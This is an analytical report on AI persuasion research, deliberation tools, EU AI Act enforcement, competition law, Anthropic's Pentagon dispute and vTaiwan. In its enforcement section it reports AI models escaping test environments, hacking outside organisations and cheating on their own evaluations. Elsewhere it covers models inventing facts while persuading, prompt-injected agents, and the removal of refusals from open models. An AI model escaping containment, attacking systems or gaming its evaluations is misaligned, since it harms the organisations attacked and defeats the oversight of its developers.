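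The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more errors but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both trials, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If so, a campaign could insist on accuracy and lose only whatever persuasion the invented claims added. But it would have little reason to insist on accuracy unless voters or regulators could catch the errors.

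In the *Nature* trial, chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Lin and colleagues used AI to check the claims, and its ratings agreed more closely with the average professional fact-checker than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Giving every party the same model would therefore not guarantee that their voters received equally accurate information.

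Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found chatting with a model 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign can send a message to anyone but needs a willing partner for a conversation, so AI persuasion could reach far more people if messages work nearly as well.

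### Newer models against skilled people

In a later trial, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

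The AI beat every other group, including the elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. It did so even though the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
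| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 participants (members of the public, tournament players and debaters) matched the AI's average, even after the coaching.

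The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The advantage extended to small acts as well as opinions. In the last study, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for Claude Opus 4.6.

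All these effects fade. In the 2025 *Science* trial, 36 to 42 per cent of the shift remained after a month, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure for the American election trial at roughly a third. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in January would therefore hardly matter in a November election, but one in the final week might. Nobody has yet measured the effect of discussing politics with the same assistant every day.

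### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional or social needs and that evidence therefore has little effect on believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 believers. Each described a theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

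In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their earlier experiment with 2,193 more people to find out which parts of it mattered. They report that average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in one study and by 14.6 in the other, or about 14 and 18 per cent, slightly less than in the original. Among people in a control group who chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs, belief changed by only 1.4 points.

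They then changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation, first study | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI presents the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI may not use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation, second study | 14.6 |
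| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |

Only the ban on facts and argument clearly weakened the effect. The study could have missed modest differences between the other versions, but it is strong evidence that believers respond to relevant facts. Most still did not abandon their theory. In the second study, 23 per cent of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning towards disbelief, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

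Facts seem to persuade people about equally well whether they think the source is an AI or an expert. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 per cent, with no significant difference between the two groups.

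*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics. The model persuaded people less when they had heard that it was politically biased. A party that convinces its supporters that AI companies are against them could therefore protect its own false claims from correction.

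Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed models to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them, and found that people are not inherently more resistant to AI that misleads. However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the instruction to be accurate and train the model not to refuse.

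Breaking news is harder, because a model can only supply counterevidence that exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about current events. But in a case like the Šimečka recording, a chatbot would have had very little to cite in the two days before the vote beyond the candidate's denial and the first expert opinions.

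### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people who disagree to find a position they share, without pushing them towards one chosen in advance. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate agreement comes from a free exchange of reasons. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups in Britain, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. It works as follows:

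1. Each member privately writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The software treats these predicted rankings as ballots and selects the draft with the broadest support.
5. Members read the selected draft and write criticisms of it.
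6. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, the software ranks them again, and the members judge the result.

The software's method of counting ballots favours compromise. Suppose that two of five members prefer draft A, then B, then C. Two others prefer C, then B, then A, and the fifth prefers B, then A, then C. Only one person likes B best, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so B wins. The method protects minorities less well when three members share a favourite, because that draft wins every comparison whatever the other two think. The minority then has to rely on the drafting and the round of criticism.

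In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Participants preferred the AI's statement about 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead. The human mediators were members of the public with a financial incentive, not professionals, though few towns could afford a professional mediator for every group of five.

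Agreement within groups also rose afterwards, by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

The main criticism is that the members never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told *The Guardian* that participants cannot explain their feelings to each other, so they miss a chance to develop empathy for the other side. She also worried that some minorities would be too small to influence a statement that harmed them. Farrell and Han's Minnesota coalition survived its split over abortion because its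 leaders had bargained with one another for years. A well-written statement cannot replace that experience, and nobody has shown that groups stand by their statement when acting on it requires sacrifices.

The system also gives power to whoever runs it. Members can criticise a draft, but they see only the drafts the software selects and cannot easily tell whether it has left out a better one. An operator who wanted a particular outcome could train the drafting model to favour it. The system does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement based on a false belief.

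In another design, citizens talk directly to each other. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, 1,574 Americans discussed gun control online with someone who disagreed with them. An AI assistant suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase some messages, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and neither side's views on guns changed. This design is less suited to producing a joint decision than the Habermas Machine, but it gives the operator fewer opportunities to steer the result.

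Evidence from real disputes is scarce. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation. Andrew Konya and colleagues went further than most in 2024 by using AI and online dialogues to help 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint demands. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with the final statements. This shows that AI can help willing people work together across a bitter divide, but the participants were already committed to peace, so it does not show that AI can persuade others to take part.

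### Re-ranking a hostile feed

AI can also change political conversation by selecting which posts people see. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in 2025. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed as it loaded, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

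After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. The effect is larger than that of leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020, but far smaller than the change of over ten points after the *America in One Room* weekend. Re-ranking could reach many more people than a weekend event, though nobody knows whether its effect would last.

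Removing a platform's algorithm does not have the same effect. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months in 2020 and found no detectable change in polarisation. What a ranking system promotes therefore probably matters more than whether a platform uses one. Re-ranking also requires someone to define hostility. A classifier that treated angry posts about police violence as partisan abuse could make feeds more pleasant but hide legitimate protest. Users would have more protection if they could choose among ranking systems from different providers.

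### From paid volunteers to real voters

Participants in these trials agreed to talk and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would spend with a campaign chatbot. A chatbot that raises a user's chance of voting for its candidate by two points, about what the pro-Harris chatbot achieved, would add 0.04 points to the candidate's share if only one voter in fifty talked with it. That is 2,000 votes out of five million, which could decide a very close race but not most others.

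Each participant in the election trials heard from one chatbot, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides, their friends and the news. Opposing chatbots might largely cancel out each other's effects, leaving the advantage with the side that had more money or a better model. The trials measure how strong one side's message can be, so they cannot predict the outcome when both sides use chatbots.

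Knowing the AI's purpose may affect participants less than one might expect. In the conspiracy experiments, announcing it made no clear difference. Nature Asia (2025) reported that people in the election trials knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the study materials show that the researchers told American participants it was neutral. Some effects lasted for months, so it is unlikely that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

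The bigger difference is that researchers chose the chatbots' goals. They randomly assigned the election chatbots to opposing sides so that the trials would not favour a candidate, and they explained the experiment to participants afterwards. Campaigns, governments and AI companies are not obliged to do either. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose assistants every week, some of them about politics. The owner of a popular assistant could influence these users without having to find people willing to talk to a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers would hold this power even if every party had equal access to their models, because suppliers can decide which positions a model will argue for.

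Voters are unlikely to notice inaccurate persuasion on their own. In the 2026 trial, people were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether few or many of the claims in the conversation were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Protection therefore has to come from developers, competing sources or outside checks.

The trials provide a method for such checks. An independent body could randomly assign volunteers to discuss an election with one of several popular assistants and compare how their opinions changed. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points (a figure chosen for illustration), the body would need about 3,500 people per assistant for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference, a sample well within the scale of these studies. It would need to repeat the test often, because two versions of GPT-4o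 released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people.

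## Observing rules in force: legal limits on AI companies and governments

Volunteers can test how a chatbot discusses an election, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty in the model needs access that only the developer can give. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand such access under the EU's AI Act. Competition authorities can also limit the power of AI companies, mainly by blocking mergers and opening up distribution. Governments face weaker legal limits than companies do, and the main American test of those limits in 2026 concerned one supplier's contract terms.

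### Which models count as systemic

The Act sets basic duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers must document how the model works, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

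Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities or reach could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens in its training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, which is above it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than is typical for that amount of training computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones.

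Providers of systemic models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks, so the persuasion trials are directly relevant to what developers should test.

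The EU's regulatory threshold for AI models is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some mediocre ones.

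These duties all concern what a model might do. A company could meet them all and still supply the only AI that Europe's ministries use, so the Act addresses centralisation only indirectly.

### What the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows evaluators to request a model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months. These powers come close to the deep, independent audit that researchers on AI-assisted coups recommend, although the rules don't mention hidden loyalties.

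In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists breaking the rules, refusing access and supplying misleading information as grounds for a fine.

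These are large powers for one executive body, and the main check on them is the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The provider also gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Citizens can file complaints, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially, but business secrecy will keep much of the technical evidence from the public.

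The Commission also has few people to do this work. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and, according to the European Commission, may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

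Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign and that the initial list included no Chinese company. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

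### The first enforcement test

The new powers came just after the kind of incident they were meant to address. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the models did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported a similar incident with Gemini.

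OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

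The companies' best defence may be that the law does not cover these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could answer that providers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that come from development. The dispute may depend partly on whether the models were already on sale when the tests took place. If the exemption covers them, regulators have the least authority when a company could build a hidden loyalty into its next model.

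Providers have complied poorly with a simpler duty, which is to publish summaries of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded most of the summaries it found C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Many were hard to find, and no provider named the specific websites it had crawled. Only one of the summaries found came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

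Four months is too short to judge the Act by its fines. The EU's Digital Markets Act began to bind large platforms in March 2024, and the Commission issued the first fines under it, against Apple and Meta, 13 months later. The Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after opening the case. So far, the AI Office has shown that it will use its power to request information, and many providers have done the minimum on transparency. This evidence can't establish whether developers test their models more carefully than they would have without the Act.

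### Competition cases

Competition authorities have been more willing to stop a company from buying a supplier or from shutting out rivals than to undo partnerships between AI developers and the large technology companies that fund them.

| Matter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's plan to buy the chip designer Arm | Nvidia gave up in February 2022 after US regulators sued |
| Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up | UK regulator treated it as a merger and cleared it, September 2024 |
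| Investments in Anthropic by Amazon and Google | UK regulator found no merger it could review, September and November 2024 |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | UK regulator closed its review, March 2025 |
| Google's monopoly in online search | US judge limited exclusive deals and ordered some data sharing but refused to make Google sell its browser, September 2025 |
| Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp | Italian regulator ordered Meta to suspend it, December 2025; the Commission opened its own case |

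The partnerships fell outside merger rules mainly because those rules depend on who controls a company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but did not find that this influence had grown into control. Even a legally independent developer can depend on an investor. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described partnerships in which AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. Such terms make it hard for a developer to switch to another cloud provider.

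Cloud computing is also concentrated. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British market and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. It recommended a further investigation of both companies, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened its own inquiries into them.

The Google ruling resembled the breakup of Bell more than the free patents of 1956, because it dealt with access to customers. It barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant as well as its search engine. But the judge, Amit Mehta, treated competition from AI chatbots as a reason for the court to show restraint, and the Justice Department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

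The Italian case suggests that competition law can work quickly when authorities use emergency orders. Meta announced its new WhatsApp terms in October 2025, and the regulator suspended them before they took full effect in January. That is much faster than the historic breakups, though an emergency order only preserves existing competition.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread power without the need for a lawsuit, because a company that downloads one can run it on its own machines, adapt it and keep its data private, and the developer cannot raise the price or switch it off. European and American policy has mostly favoured them. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In 2024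 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged companies to release them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average, and the best ones were still some months behind in December 2026. A city government or a newspaper with the hardware to run one can therefore do most of what a customer of the leading companies can. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so running it well requires a server with several expensive chips.

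A short lag also means dangerous abilities spread soon after they appear. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Users with the right data could probably train some of the missing skill back in. Such filtering slows misuse a little, but general progress soon outweighs it.

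Open-weight models may also replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call the models' use a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

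The danger depends on the kind of reliance. A downloaded model can't send data to Beijing by itself, but it can have flaws or political slants that its users never notice. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The US government has an interest in the result, but other researchers can repeat the tests because the model is public. Users also rely on the developer for new versions, and would fall behind if it stopped publishing them.

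Barring these models from power grids and defence contracts is easier to justify than a general ban, which would leave American start-ups with fewer alternatives to the largest American companies. The chairs' proposal for domestic open models would reduce both kinds of dependence, but somebody would have to pay to develop models that others can use for free.

### Who limits governments

The AI Act bans some state uses of AI, including social scoring, in which officials treat people unfairly because of unrelated behaviour. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must normally approve each such use in advance. But the Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, and a government that wants to monitor its opponents is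 likely to claim that doing so is a matter of national security.

Hungary exposed another gap in the EU's AI Act in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act. The Act's outright ban on police use of facial recognition covers only live identification. Searches of recorded footage fall under its rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027. National authorities also enforce many of the Act's prohibitions, so a government that breaks them may have appointed the officials responsible for enforcing them.

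American law leaves more to the executive. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a bill to end the practice passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. In a March court filing, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and warned about applying AI to it. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes therefore does little to limit surveillance.

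### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The filing came from a lawsuit over such a promise. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

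Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because Hegseth had based it on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked both President Trump's government-wide ban on its products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access models already running on military systems.

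The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear that overly constrained AI could shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

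The government's supporters have a serious democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, objects to a supplier keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But a contract term works as a veto only if the army can't buy from another capable supplier. Following the advice to use several AI providers therefore protects a government from a disloyal supplier but also makes a principled one easy to replace.

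The designation affected more than one contract. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to drop its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Other developers will have noticed, and if a supplier trained military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as several researchers on coups recommend, an administration could try to label that training a supply-chain risk too. Congress could prevent this by writing the two disputed limits, or others it prefers, into law, so that neither the company nor the official who wants to use the system would make the decision.

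### Limits that companies propose for themselves

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

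(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is useful because it takes little computation and because, in the past, models that predicted text better have usually been more capable in general.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so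 a limit on perplexity alone could fail to restrain the most worrying abilities.

A broader set of tests could fix the measure but would not settle who enforces the limit. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law unless a government authorises the agreement. They also have no authority over developers who don't sign, and open-weight developers a few months behind would soon reach the limit. If those developers respected it, the leaders would lose their advantage and power would be more dispersed, but otherwise the signatories would be under pressure to abandon it. The AI Office's right to inspect models could help verify such a limit in Europe, but no authority has similar powers over every leading developer.

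### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Critics of regulation object that only large companies can afford to comply. Evidence from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives this objection some support. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that concentration among those vendors rose by 17 per cent. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that new releases fell by half. Some of the lost vendors and apps may have been the ones that handled data badly, but the market became harder to enter.

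The AI Act's strictest duties apply to a much smaller group. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs 14 million dollars, which few hobbyists will spend. If compliance cost 1.4 million dollars, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add a tenth to the cost of that run but only 0.14 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar one. Relative to training costs, the burden would be heaviest for companies just above the threshold, where a challenger to the leaders is likely to be.

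Lobbying records count against the idea that incumbents wanted these rules to protect them from competitors. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate influence, found that the digital industry was spending 151 million euros a year on EU lobbying. In 2023 *Time* obtained documents in which OpenAI urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, also pushed for lighter rules, as one would expect if the rules hurt challengers. Anthropic, however, endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models, which applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

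It is too early to tell from market shares whether the Act favors incumbents. Nvidia's lead in AI chips and the dominance of the large cloud companies predate it. Chinese open-weight models have gained American customers even though most of their developers publish no training summaries in Europe, which suggests that weak enforcement may help companies that ignore the rules more than strict rules help incumbents. Legislators can limit the risk of favoring incumbents by tying the heaviest duties to revenue, as California did, or by raising the compute threshold as training gets cheaper.

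## Observing civic tools in use: Polis, Community Notes and public input to AI models

Officials and company executives decide most of what the AI rules say. Some newer tools let large numbers of ordinary people take part in public decisions, and a few have run for years outside the laboratory. Farrell and Han suspect that such tools collect opinions without giving anyone power, so it matters whether each tool gave its participants power or only a hearing. Participants have power if their decision takes effect even when those in authority would have preferred a different one, and only a hearing if those in authority listen but can still ignore them.

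### From an occupied parliament to vTaiwan

On 18 March 2014, hundreds of Taiwanese students stormed their parliament to stop a trade agreement with China, which they feared would give Beijing too much influence over Taiwan's economy. The protest became known as the Sunflower Movement. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the speaker of parliament promised on 6 April that lawmakers would not review the agreement until there was a mechanism for public oversight. This concession showed that the students had power, because the government had wanted to push the agreement through.

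The government then invited the activists to build a platform to help it communicate better with young people. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers that had helped lead the protest, launched vTaiwan in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how vTaiwan combined online discussion of proposed laws with meetings between citizens, officials, companies and experts.

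Much of the online discussion took place on Polis, an open-source tool from Seattle. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement, which limits trolling. The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, uses the rows to place everyone on a map, and groups people who vote alike. It does this without data on anyone's party, age or income.

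Polis then scores each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the different groups. If 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that wins 70 per cent of both groups scores 0.49. The difference from majority voting is clearest when one group is much larger, as in this invented example:

| Statement | Approval in a group with 80% of participants | Approval in a group with 20% | Overall approval | Polis score |
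|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Polis favours B, even though A would win a majority vote. The software also adds two votes, one of them an agreement, to each group's count to avoid overrating statements that few people have seen. Three agreements out of three votes therefore count as 4/5, or 80 per cent, instead of 100 per cent.

This form of bridging would help the Muslims in Masley's imaginary town, because a statement has to win over the small group as well as the large one. But it also gives a small group something close to a veto. A few dozen coordinated accounts could exploit this by voting alike until the software classified them as a group. Statements that everybody accepts can also be vague. In vTaiwan's debate about the ride-hailing company Uber, one of the most popular statements was that the government should set up a fair regulatory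 regime.

### What governments did with the results

The Uber debate was vTaiwan's best-known success. Within days, participants had split into a group that supported the company and an opposing group about twice as large. Each side wanted more votes, so people began to write statements that the other side might accept, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements won almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, not yet a minister, took them into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along the same lines.

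A vTaiwan debate about selling alcohol online also produced an agreement, but it never became law. Merchants, internet companies and groups worried about children had argued for years without result. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan and agreed within weeks on sales through a handful of platforms, payment by credit card and collection from convenience stores. The government sent parliament a bill based on these ideas, but a new president then took office and withdrew all pending bills.

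By August 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and according to its website 80 per cent of them had led to "decisive government action". This is the organisers' own count, and it doesn't show how often the government would have acted anyway. The government also chose the topics, sending vTaiwan questions about the digital economy and keeping for itself pensions and labour law, which many more people cared about. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create the platform, called it "a tiger without teeth" because nobody had to follow its recommendations. A legislator from the ruling party admitted that the platform had nearly ended at times.

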